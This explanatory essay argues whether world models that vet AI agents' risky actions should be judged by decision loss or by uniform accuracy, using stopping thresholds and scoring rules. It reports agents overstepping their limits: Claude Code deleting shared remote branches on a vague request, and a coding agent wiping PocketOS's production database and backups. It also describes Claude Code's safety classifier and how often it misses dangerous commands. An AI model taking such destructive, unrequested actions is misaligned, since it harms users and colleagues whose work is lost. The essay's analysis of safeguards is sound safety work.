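# Decision-useful versus uniformly accurate prediction in world models for risky agent actions

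## The argument and the ideas it uses

An AI agent that runs commands, edits files or steers a vehicle can use a world model to predict what an action will do before taking it. Builders often fit and grade these models by uniform accuracy, which means average prediction error with every case weighted equally. Under a rival standard, a model is decision-useful if acting on its predictions keeps the expected loss low. When a few rare outcomes do most of the damage, the same two models can rank in opposite orders under the two standards, and some researchers conclude that builders should care most about predicting the damage.

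*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such risky action, taken from the AI company Anthropic's internal log of misbehavior by its agents. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Local branches exist only on the programmer's own machine, while remote ones sit on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic classes the deletion as irreversible and destructive, and attributes it to overeagerness, since the agent was trying to help but took a vague request too far.

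### World models and how agents consult them

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action in a given situation. The prediction is often a probability distribution, p(next state | history, action). The agent's policy, by contrast, maps a situation to an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to philosophical accounts of mental models, such as Kenneth Craik's of 1943, and its machine-learning form to work by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2018.

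Many researchers now use "world model" more loosely, for video generators and other systems that produce plausible futures. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this broad use from a narrow one, in which the model must predict what would happen if the agent chose a particular action, and how good that outcome would be. The argument about failures concerns the narrow use.

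The prediction can take many forms, including text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model trained on more than ten million recorded interactions in seven kinds of software environment, including the command-line terminal. Given the session so far and a new command, the model generates the text that the terminal should display next. For the branch deletion, such a model might correctly generate the confirmation that each branch is gone. But the terminal wouldn't show whether a colleague still needed one of those branches, so a prediction can match the next observation word for word and still leave out what makes the action a mistake.

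*Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent consults a model of this kind in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The agent proposes several candidate actions. For each one, the world model produces a short description of what would change on the screen, then an image of the resulting screen. The agent compares these predictions and executes only the action it picks. Trying each candidate in the application itself would work less well, because undo works only in some contexts and a single wrong step can corrupt a document.

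*SafePred* (2026) is a guardrail for agents that operate computers. It discards candidate actions that the world model predicts will lead to a high-risk state, whether immediately or later. For example, deleting log files can seem harmless but cause problems if someone later needs them for an audit. Builders also use world models to generate training experience for a policy or to test one (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Safe World Models*), but the argument applies most directly when the agent consults the model to choose an action.

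Suppose a world model had predicted the outcome before Claude Code could delete the remote branches. A failure is an outcome that causes serious damage or defeats the task, and the loss of a colleague's work would count. If the model had predicted no failure, that would have been a miss, meaning an unpredicted failure. If the user had wanted the branches deleted and the model had predicted a failure, that would have been a false alarm. The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that would fail. The cost ratio is how many times worse it is to let one failure happen than to stop one safe action. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is the simplest average score.

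### The argument in four premises

The case for favouring failures runs as follows.

1. The world model's predictions decide whether the agent acts.
2. A miss costs far more than a false alarm.
3. Failures are rare, so an average score hardly registers them.
4. Builders have limited data, model capacity and computation, so they pay for accuracy in one place with accuracy elsewhere.

Therefore, builders should tune the model for failures, and should judge it by how well it predicts them.

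The argument relies on all four premises. If misses and false alarms were equally harmful, it would be right to count every error equally. If improving accuracy took no resources, builders would improve every prediction at once and there would be nothing to argue about.

How much predictions control actions varies between systems. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) examines agents that can choose whether to run a simulation before acting. In its worked example, an agent locked in a room can break down a metal door or crawl through a vent, and cannot undo either choice. The paper finds that current agents fail to use simulations for foresight, and an agent that ignores them gains nothing from better ones. Agents may also have safeguards besides prediction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 80% of the actions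 its customers' agents take come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval.

Human approval is a weak safeguard, though. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and since August 2026 it has replaced the approval prompts by default on most of Anthropic's subscription plans. The classifier judges whether the user authorised an action more than it forecasts consequences, so it is not strictly a world model. But as in the premise, an automatic judgement decides whether the command runs.

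In software, missing a dangerous action can do far more harm than blocking a safe one. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with all its backups, in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. By contrast, when Claude Code's classifier blocks a harmless action, Anthropic says the usual result is a single retry, in which the agent reconsiders and generally finds another way. The difference is smaller in other settings. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a car that keeps waiting at a junction can cause a deadlock or provoke other drivers into less predictable behaviour. Even in Claude Code false alarms add up, since three blocks in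 a row, or twenty in a session, send the decision back to the user.

Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents built on its models and judged 0.8% of them, roughly 8,000, to be irreversible. Sending an email to a customer is irreversible but usually fine, so the share of actions that do serious damage is presumably much smaller. That share also depends on which actions one counts. Claude Code allows file reads and edits inside the project without a check, so the actions its classifier checks are riskier on average than the agent's actions as a whole.

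Because failures are rare, builders have few to learn from, a problem that researchers on autonomous driving call the curse of rarity. Rarity also hides the resulting weakness from anyone who looks only at the average error. *Where World Models Break* (2026), from Northwestern Polytechnical University in China, criticises existing evaluations for averaging errors over ordinary queries. It searched instead for realistic combinations of situation and action that make a world model's predictions collapse, and found reproducible failures that the conventional evaluations had not revealed.

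The premise about limited resources has the longest history. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model that predicts the next step well does not always produce good control of a task. Yu and colleagues go further, arguing that a globally accurate model is sufficient for planning but unnecessary, and impossible to achieve with finite capacity. Most actions in office software change a small part of the screen, and Guan and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict every pixel wastes capacity on the background. They instead had the model first describe only the changes that matter for the next decision.

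This premise is also the most open to doubt. A model has to trade accuracy on ordinary outcomes for accuracy on failures only once it has reached the limit of its capacity, and what it learns from ordinary outcomes may help it recognise bad ones. Improving its predictions overall may therefore be the most efficient way to improve its predictions of failures.

### A running example

An invented example shows how far the two standards can diverge. An agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of which would fail, for a base rate of 0.1%. A miss costs 500 units and a false alarm costs 1, for a cost ratio of 500. Model A catches 2 of the failures and raises 5 false alarms, while Model B catches 9 and raises 400. The table compares them with two policies that need no model.

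| | Failures caught | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 8 | 5 | 99.87% | 4,005 |
| Model B | 9 | 1 | 400 | 95.99% | 900 |
| Never stop | 0 | 10 | 0 | 99.90% | 5,000 |
| Stop everything | 10 | 0 | 9,990 | 0.10% | 9,990 |

The loss is the number of false alarms plus 500 times the number of misses. Having no check at all is the most accurate of the four policies, and model B is almost four percentage points less accurate than model A. But B's loss is less than a quarter of A's. The rankings differ because ten failures in 10,000 actions can change accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, however badly a model handles them.

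Model B would still be tiresome to work with, because 400 of the 409 actions it stops are safe. If letting a harmful action through is c times as bad as stopping a safe one, model A loses 8c + 5 and model B loses c + 400, so B is better only when c exceeds about 56. A could easily be the better choice for an agent working in a disposable copy of a repository, where a deletion wastes only a few minutes.

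### Three readings of the conclusion

The table does not show why model B behaves differently from model A. B might have better information about which actions fail, or it might equally be the same model with the same forecasts, instructed to stop at a lower level of risk. The phrase "tune the model for failures" has the same ambiguity and could refer to any of three proposals.

One option is to bias the forecasts by training the model to report more risk than the evidence supports, so that an action with a 0.1% chance of failing is reported as having, say, a 5% chance. An agent that stops at a fixed level of predicted risk will then stop more often. The drawback is that the forecast is no longer an accurate estimate of the chance of failure. Anyone who moves the model to a setting where failures do less harm has to work out how much exaggeration to remove.

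Another approach is to put more modelling effort into failures without biasing the forecasts. The builder collects more examples of failure, gives more of the model's capacity to the features that distinguish them, or runs longer simulations when an action looks dangerous. Ma and colleagues, whose "risk-informed world model" is a recent proposal of this type, want modelling resources to go where they could change a decision. They also note that builders who train on extra examples of rare events must recalibrate the probabilities, that is, bring them back into line with observed frequencies. Otherwise, if half the training examples are failures, the model may give failure a probability far above the true rate of one in a thousand.

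The mildest proposal changes only the decision rule. The agent keeps the same forecasts but stops at a lower predicted probability of failure. How low that threshold should be depends on how harmful a failure would be compared with an unnecessary stop. Claude Code's classifier comes close to an example. It has two stages, which receive the same input apart from the final instruction. The first must answer yes or no immediately and "err on the side of blocking". In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones drawn from real sessions. When the second stage reviewed the actions flagged by the first, the full system blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but let through 17% of the dangerous ones. The second stage also reasons before answering, which may explain some of the difference, and the dangerous set held only 52 actions. Still, much of the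 first stage's caution came from its instruction, with no change to the underlying model.

A decision rule can only use differences that the forecasts contain. If a world model assigns the same risk to deleting shared branches as to listing the files in a folder, no threshold will stop one and allow the other, and the builder has to improve the model. Someone who believes in uniform accuracy can therefore accept a lower threshold without conceding anything about how to build a world model. The disagreement is over whether builders should go further, by exaggerating the forecasts or by shifting effort from ordinary outcomes to failures.

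## Unequal costs and when to stop an action

An agent that acts on forecasts needs a threshold of predicted risk at which to stop. A builder can calculate that threshold from the costs alone, without knowing how the world model works. It is harder to decide whether the costs should also shape the model.

### The stopping threshold

Let p be the probability that an action fails, L the cost of the failure, and c the cost of stopping an action that would have been safe. If the agent runs the action, the expected cost is pL. If it stops the action, it loses c only when the action was safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c. Stopping is cheaper when

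(1 − p)c < pL

Adding pc to both sides gives c < p(c + L), so the agent should stop when

p > c / (c + L)

In the running example, c is 1 and L is 500, so the stopping threshold is 1/501, or about 0.002. The agent should stop even an action with a 99.5% chance of going well, because its 0.005 chance of going badly is above the threshold. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives the same formula for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease, and describes it as a standard result of decision theory.

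The formula assumes that stopping a dangerous action costs nothing, which is wrong if stopping means asking a person, whose time costs the same whether or not the danger was real. In that case c is compared with pL, and the threshold becomes c/L. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives this version for language-model agents that can carry out a task or hand it to a human. At a cost ratio of 500, the two thresholds differ by only about 0.000004. At a ratio of 2 they are 0.33 and 0.5, so the choice of formula matters only when the two costs are close.

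Some builders may not want to rely on expected cost alone. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate that lets an agent proceed only if the expected loss is no greater than the cost of abstaining and the probability of a large loss is below a fixed limit. The second condition is useful when nobody trusts the estimate of L, because it applies even when the average loss looks small.

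### How the cost ratio changes the choice of model

The table compares model A, the more cautious model B and the two policies that need no model over a range of cost ratios. A false alarm always costs 1, and the set of actions each model stops does not change between rows.

| Cost ratio | Stopping threshold | Never stop | Model A | Model B | Stop everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 13 | 401 | 9,990 |
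| 10 | 0.09 | 100 | 85 | 410 | 9,990 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 1,000 | 805 | 500 | 9,990 |
| 500 | 0.0020 | 5,000 | 4,005 | 900 | 9,990 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 80,005 | 10,400 | 9,990 |

Running every action is the best choice when a failure is up to 2.5 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. Model A is best from there to about 56 times, model B from about 56 to 9,590 times, and stopping every action beyond that. A builder who believes only that a failure is between 100 and 5,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop can therefore choose model B without a more precise estimate.

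The last row shows a limit to the argument from unequal costs. If a failure is bad enough, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to forbid the whole class of action, regardless of what the world model predicts. The argument for better failure prediction applies when failures are serious but the agent still has to get some work done.

A single agent will also face many cost ratios. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example from banking. The bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these numbers, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%. An agent's commands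 vary at least as much, from deleting a temporary file to deleting a customer database, so a single threshold would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

Elkan also warns that people who write down costs often measure them from inconsistent starting points. In a well-known dataset of German loan applications, the published costs are 0 for refusing a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one. But the bank lends nothing in either case, so its cash flow is the same. The 1 is forgone profit, which whoever set the costs counted as a loss when the bank refused a good customer but not as a gain when it accepted one. A builder could make the same mistake by penalizing an agent for the time a blocked command would have saved without crediting it for the time saved by the commands that run.

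### Why the best single-number forecast is biased

Some forecasts are quantities, such as how long a job will take. Classical prediction theory assumes that the cost of an error grows with its square, regardless of direction, which makes the mean the best forecast. Granger (2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, first published in 1969, objected that in economics and management an error in one direction often costs more than an equal error in the other. He suggested adding a constant to the forecast to move it away from the costlier kind of error.

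Suppose an agent must announce how long a database upgrade will keep a service offline. Each minute of overrun costs 9 units, because customers expect the service back, and each unused minute costs 1. The world model forecasts a normal distribution with a mean of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 10. Announcing one more minute saves 9 units if the upgrade is still running at that point and wastes 1 if it has finished. The extra minute is worthwhile as long as the chance that the upgrade is still running exceeds one in ten, so the agent should announce the 90th percentile of the forecast, 72.8 minutes.

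*Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) gives the general rule that if each unit of underprediction incurs loss a and each unit of overprediction incurs loss b, the best forecast is the a/(a + b) quantile. The outcome then has a probability of b/(a + b) of exceeding the forecast. This probability is the stopping threshold in another form, the loss from needless caution divided by the sum of the two losses.

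Announcing 72.8 minutes instead of 60 cuts the expected cost from about 40 units to about 18 but raises the mean squared error from 100 to 264. Anyone who graded the announcements by that measure would therefore prefer 60 minutes, despite its higher expected cost.

The right amount of bias depends on how uncertain the forecast is. For a routine upgrade with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the best announcement is 62.6 minutes. If the agent still added 12.8 minutes to the mean, its expected cost would be about 13, compared with 8 for announcing the mean itself. Christoffersen and Diebold show more generally that Granger's constant correction, which is right for normally distributed outcomes with constant variance, can be worse than no correction when uncertainty is unusually low.

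Costs may also grow faster than the error does. The economist Hal Varian introduced a loss function for such cases in the 1970s, called LINEX because it is roughly linear on one side of zero and exponential on the other:

loss = b(exp(ae) − ae − 1)

Here e is the outcome minus the forecast, b sets the scale, and a positive value of a penalizes underprediction more than overprediction. For a normal distribution with variance σ², the best forecast is the mean plus aσ²/2. If a is 0.2, the agent in the example should add 10 minutes to the mean when the standard deviation is 10 minutes, and 90 minutes when it is 30. The correction grows with the variance because the exponential makes a few very long overruns account for most of the expected loss.

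In *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, Zellner (1986) used LINEX loss to criticise economists who treated any bias in a forecast as a sign of irrationality. Under this loss, the standard unbiased forecast from a regression has a higher expected loss than a biased one, whatever the true values of the regression coefficients. Zellner noted that almost all the professional forecasters in one survey had underestimated inflation, while most had overestimated economic growth. They might have been irrational, or responding sensibly because errors in one direction did more harm, or unlucky in the period studied, and their errors alone were not enough to tell which. Similarly, if a world model predicts too many failures, someone who sees only its errors can't tell whether it fits badly or is deliberately cautious.

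### The case for leaving the forecasts honest

These results give very little support for training a world model to exaggerate risk. The agent had to bias the announced time because the announcement was the decision, so a single number had to reflect both the forecast and the costs. Given the full distribution, one agent can use the 90th percentile while another, with different costs, uses the median. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, concluded that forecasters generally need to provide the whole distribution. When an action can only succeed or fail, a single probability of success, not adjusted for costs, provides the whole distribution.

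A proponent of uniform accuracy can therefore argue that unequal costs should change the decision rule but never the model. If an action has a 1% chance of failing, the agent should run it at a cost ratio of 50 and stop it at a cost ratio of 500. The 1% forecast is right in both cases, so only the threshold for stopping has to change.

Exaggerating risk can also do harm. *Act or Escalate?* proves that if an agent uses the correct threshold but its probabilities are all off by the same amount, the expected cost rises with the size of that error, in either direction. A builder who inflates the forecasts and lowers the threshold counts the cost of failure twice. If a failure is 500 times as bad as an unnecessary stop and the model predicts ten times the true risk, the agent stops actions whose true risk is as low as 0.0002, as if a failure were 5,000 times as bad.

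Builders often introduce this kind of exaggeration by changing the mix of training examples, and Elkan worked out how large the change has to be. If a classifier normally predicts failure when failure is more likely than not, the builder can set its effective threshold to c/(c + L) by multiplying the number of safe examples by c/L. At a cost ratio of 500, this reduces the 9,990 safe actions in the running example to about 20, alongside the 10 failures. Giving the safe examples less weight has the same effect without discarding any. But Elkan argued that such rebalancing made little difference to the Bayesian and decision-tree methods then in common use. He recommended training on the unaltered data and applying the costs afterwards.

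A more recent result supports that advice. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) proved that no decision rule based only on a model's forecast does better than recalibrating the forecast and then applying the threshold set by the costs. This is a strong argument against biasing the forecasts. It doesn't rule out putting more effort into predicting failures, because the proof takes the model's information as given.

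### When calibrated forecasts hide the danger

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 100 touch production, the live system that customers use. Only one command fails, and it is one of those 100. A first world model doesn't distinguish the two kinds of command, so it gives every command a 0.001 chance of failing. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, since one command in 1,000 fails. But 0.001 is below the stopping threshold of 0.002, so the agent runs everything and loses 500. A threshold below 0.001 would be worse, because the agent would stop all 1,000 commands and lose 999.

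A second model separates the two kinds of command. It gives production commands a 0.01 chance of failing and the rest no chance. The agent stops the 100 production commands, 99 of them unnecessarily, and loses 99. Both models are calibrated and both agents use the same correct threshold, but the agent with the first model loses five times as much.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure what the first model lacks with the grouping loss, which is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that receive the same forecast. They split the avoidable cost of a decision into a part due to miscalibration, which recalibration removes, and a part due to grouping, which it can't. In the production example, the first part is zero and the second is 401 per thousand commands. They also give bounds on the second part that require an estimate of the variance but not the individual probabilities. Here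 the bounds are about 4 and about 542 per thousand commands. The range is wide because the variance alone doesn't show whether the true risks lie on opposite sides of the threshold, and a difference between two risks on the same side adds no avoidable cost.

They tested the split on six pretrained language models and 14 hate speech datasets, with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Their estimate of the total avoidable cost accounted for 83% of the variation in how much fine-tuning improved decisions. Standard measures, including AUROC and the average squared error of the probabilities, accounted for at most 20%. More elaborate recalibration methods were no better than a simple one, while fine-tuning brought further gains. This suggests that pretrained models can still have useful information to learn after recalibration reaches its limit. But the fine-tuning gave no extra weight to costly errors,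 so all these results are also compatible with aiming for uniform accuracy.

In the production example, the second model is more accurate as well as more useful, so training for accuracy should eventually lead to it. With limited resources, though, such training may put other distinctions first. Suppose the first model has room to learn only one more distinction, either about production or about which 200 commands will print a harmless warning. Learning about production would improve the forecast of a single failure, while learning about the warnings would correct 200 predictions. Learning about the warnings would therefore improve the average score more, although they make no difference to what the agent should do.

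*Bellman Language Models* (2026) gives a practical example of prediction errors that don't matter. When a test fails at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, the cause may be a real fault in the new code or a test that fails at random. Dismissing a real fault wastes two developer-hours, withdrawing good code wastes one, and asking a person takes a quarter of an hour either way. If running the test again is no longer worthwhile, the way to lose the least time on average is to dismiss the result when the probability of a real fault is below 0.125, withdraw the code when it is above 0.75, and ask a person in between. An estimate of 0.3 that should have been 0.5 does no harm, because both lead to asking a person. Similarly, at a cost ratio of 500, there is no benefit in a world model distinguishing a 20% risk from a 60% risk, but there is a large benefit in it distinguishing 0.05% from 1%.

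A correct probability would work for every cost ratio, but a model with limited capacity will get some probabilities wrong, and the costs determine which errors matter most. Elkan describes an early example. Decision trees sort cases by a series of questions, and a standard program for building them removes questions that add little accuracy. When all classes but one are rare, the program often removes every question and assigns every case to the common class. Elkan calls the result "useless for decision-making" when missing a rare case has a high cost, even though he otherwise advises against changing the training data.

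Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, showed that a model can do better at one threshold when its training concentrates there. They recreated an artificial problem in which a straight line separates the cases above any given level of risk from those below it. The slope of the line changes with the level, so a linear model can't fit every level at once. Ordinary training produced a compromise that was wrong at a threshold of 0.3, while training that gave most weight to probabilities near 0.3 came close to the right line.

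The gain on real data was smaller. On medical records of 724 people, some with diabetes, the tailored model did significantly better only when one kind of error was weighted 19 times as heavily as the other. The improvement was borderline at 9 times, and the model did slightly worse when the errors were weighted equally. Buja and colleagues expected tailoring to help flexible models less than linear ones, because flexible models require less compromise. Large neural networks are much more flexible than any model in that experiment, so the result is weak evidence about today's world models.

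Even when concentrating on costly errors helps, training with the actual cost ratio may be the wrong way to do it. *Considering Cost Asymmetry in Learning Classifiers* (Bach, Heckerman and Horvitz, 2006) trained linear classifiers at many cost ratios on 11 datasets, then selected the classifier that did best at the ratio that applied in use. On eight of the datasets, this did significantly better than training at the applicable ratio and adjusting the threshold afterwards, though only for between 4% and 26% of the ratios tested. For very lopsided costs, the paper's analysis implies that the training ratio should almost always be less extreme than the real one, because training minimises a smooth approximation of the cost that is least accurate in extreme cases. A builder facing a cost ratio of 500 would therefore do better to try several lower ratios than to weight each failure 500 times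 as heavily.

Theory suggests when fitting a model for decisions should help. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary fitting with fitting that minimises losses from the resulting decisions. Fitting for decisions does better when no setting of the model can match reality, but ordinary fitting can do better when the model is nearly right. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) shows that if a model can match reality exactly, then with enough data ordinary fitting is better across the whole distribution of avoidable losses, as well as on average. No world model can represent every server and every colleague's intentions, so the case where the model can't match reality seems closer to the truth. How much closer must be measured,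 and the advantage of fitting for decisions should shrink as models improve.

### When failures dominate the risk

Failures dominate the risk when they make up most of the total expected loss. Costly failures can still fall short of that if they are rare enough, or if ordinary errors are expensive enough. If π is the base rate, L the cost of a failure and m the average loss from ordinary mispredictions per action that doesn't fail, the share due to failures is

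πL / (πL + (1 − π)m)

In the running example, with no check in place, the 10 failures cause a loss of 5,000. An ordinary misprediction might make the agent choose a slower method or repeat a step. If such errors add a loss of 0.1 on each of the other 9,990 actions, they total 999, and failures account for 83% of the overall loss. If they add 1 each, failures account for only 33%, and a builder who concentrated on failures would neglect two-thirds of the loss. The share from failures falls below half once m, the average loss from an ordinary misprediction, exceeds about 0.5, or a thousandth of the loss from a failure. This average should include the many mispredictions that change nothing and so add no loss.

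The share of the total loss that comes from missed failures also changes as the model improves. If the agent adopts model B and each ordinary error adds 0.1 to the loss, the one remaining miss adds 500, false alarms add 400, and errors on the safe actions that still run add 959, so the miss is now only 27% of the total. A builder who kept prioritizing failures would be working on the smaller part of the loss.

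Reducing the cost of failures also reduces their share of the loss. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by what it takes to reverse them. Some change nothing, some have an exact inverse, some need a costly remedy, and some have no remedy. The costs of the last two kinds depend on the available actions, so a better planner or language model can't reduce them once an action has turned out to be wrong. To reduce them, builders have to change the tools, for example by making deletions reversible by default. If reliable backups cut the cost of a failure in the running example from 500 to 20, the stopping threshold rises from 0.002 to 0.048. With ordinary errors still adding 0.1 to the loss, the share due to failures drops from 83% to 17%.

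## Scoring predictions of rare failures

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. Over three months he had stated, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the counts.

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado |
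|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley's forecasts could still have been useful. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed tornado as a loss of c, their total loss is 23c + 72, compared with 51c for never warning and 2,752 for always warning. Finley's forecasts therefore give the smallest loss when c is between about 2.6 and 117.

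Gilbert and others proposed better measures within months. Gilbert left out the 2,680 easy successes and divided the 28 correct warnings by the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gives 23%. Subtracting the correct warnings that Finley could have expected by luck lowers this to 22%. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast and subtracted the share of quiet periods in which Finley raised a false alarm, which gives 0.52. Because quiet periods outnumbered tornadoes by 54 to 1, one extra miss lowers Peirce's measure as much as 54 extra false alarms. The climate sets this ratio, regardless of how much harm a tornado does. Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit per forecast, which lets the user set the costs. Murphy thinks this may have been the first analysis of what weather forecasts are worth.

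Researchers still commonly report accuracy despite these objections. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that tested yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% used a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its actual probability estimate.

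### What different scores register

The third premise of the argument for favouring failures is that they barely affect an average score. Finley's case shows this for accuracy, but a world model can give probabilities, which other scores use.

Suppose two forecasters assess the 10,000 actions in the running example, 10 of which fail. Forecaster 1 gives every action a 0.001 chance of failing. Forecaster 2 gives 100 actions a 0.09 chance, and 9 of them fail. It gives the other 9,900 a chance of about 0.0001, and one of them fails. Both forecasters are calibrated, but only forecaster 2's probabilities distinguish the more dangerous actions from the rest.

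The table compares the forecasters on four common scores and on decision loss. Decision loss is the total loss to an agent that stops an action when its predicted risk exceeds the threshold of 0.002. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Log loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failing action has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half.

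| | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, if a forecast above 0.5 means "failure" | 99.90% | 99.90% | none |
| Brier score | 0.00100 | 0.00092 | −8% |
| Log loss | 0.0079 | 0.0040 | −49% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.945 | +0.445 |
| Decision loss at a cost ratio of 500 | 5,000 | 591 | −88% |

Accuracy doesn't change because neither forecaster gives a risk above 0.5. The Brier score changes little because 0.09 is still far from 1. Each of the nine failures that forecaster 2 picks out adds 0.83 to the total squared error, compared with almost 1 for forecaster 1. Log loss depends on ratios between probabilities, so raising a forecast from 0.001 to 0.09 cuts the penalty for each of those failures from 6.9 to 2.4.

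AUROC shows the improvement clearly because it compares failing actions with safe ones, so the rarity of failures doesn't affect it. But it measures only how well the forecasts rank the actions. If forecaster 2 divided every probability by 1,000, its AUROC would stay at 0.945, while an agent using the same stopping threshold would run every action and lose 5,000.

The third premise is therefore right about accuracy and the Brier score, half right about log loss, and wrong about AUROC. Builders usually train classifiers and language models by minimising log loss, so a builder who trains a classifier to predict failure directly is usually already using a score that rewards finding rare failures.

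A world model usually predicts much more than whether an action fails, though. Suppose it generates 200 words of terminal output for each action, with an average log loss of 0.1 per word, or 20 per action. Replacing forecaster 1's knowledge of failures with forecaster 2's would reduce that total by about 0.004, or 0.02%. For such a model, the premise holds even under log loss, because ordinary detail contributes far more to the total than information about failure does.

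### Scores as averages over decisions

The differences between the scores follow from a result about proper scoring rules. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), Schervish introduced a way to compare forecasters that includes every proper scoring rule, and every simple choice between two actions, as special cases. For yes-or-no events, any proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of decision losses over all possible stopping thresholds:

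score = ∫ w(t) D(t) dt, for t from 0 to 1

Here D(t) is the average loss per action for an agent that stops when the predicted risk exceeds t. A false alarm has a loss of t and a miss has a loss of 1 − t, so t is the correct threshold for those losses. The weight w(t) determines how much each threshold contributes to the score.

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is very large when t is near 0 or 1. Accuracy puts all the weight on a threshold of 0.5, where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

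The Brier score's even weighting of thresholds implies a strange assumption about how bad misses are relative to false alarms. A threshold of t is appropriate when a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. Half of the score's weight therefore goes to cases in which a false alarm is worse than a miss. Only 1% goes to cases in which a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.2% to those in which it is more than 500 times as bad. The two forecasters in the example lead to identical decisions at every threshold above 0.09, so 91% of the weight falls on thresholds where they do not differ. Log loss gives about as much weight to thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01 as to those between 0.01 and 0.1, whereas the Brier score gives the higher range ten times as much.

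The choice of scoring rule can change how forecasters rank. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten people who had forecast the same 21 world events. The rankings under the Brier score and log loss had a correlation of only 0.15, and the person ranked third under the Brier score came last under log loss because of extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. The sample is small, but the result contradicts the common belief that all proper scoring rules give similar rankings.

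A drawback of log loss is that it gives weight to thresholds of one in a million and below, which correspond to cost ratios that few builders face. If a model assigns zero probability of failure to even one action that then fails, its log loss is infinite, however good its other forecasts are.

A builder who knows roughly how harmful failures are can choose the weights directly. Flores and colleagues restrict the Brier score to a range of plausible thresholds. Their method raises forecasts below the range to its lower end and reduces forecasts above the range to its upper end. It then computes the Brier score and subtracts the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment. The result is proportional to the average decision loss over the chosen range.

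Suppose a builder believes that a failure is between 100 and 5,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, so the right threshold is between about 0.0002 and 0.01. Restricted to that range, forecaster 2's score is 85% lower than forecaster 1's, which is close to the 88% reduction in decision loss. The builder can calculate this restricted score without knowing exactly how many times as bad a failure is.

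Flores and colleagues tried the method on predictions of breast cancer. Doctors may offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is high enough, but guidelines differ on whether the threshold is 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, trained with an internal threshold of 2%, had a much worse Brier score than the three others (0.0415 compared with 0.0263). When the score covered only thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, that model was the best of the four by 18%. A hospital that chose by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the model most useful for deciding whom to offer tamoxifen.

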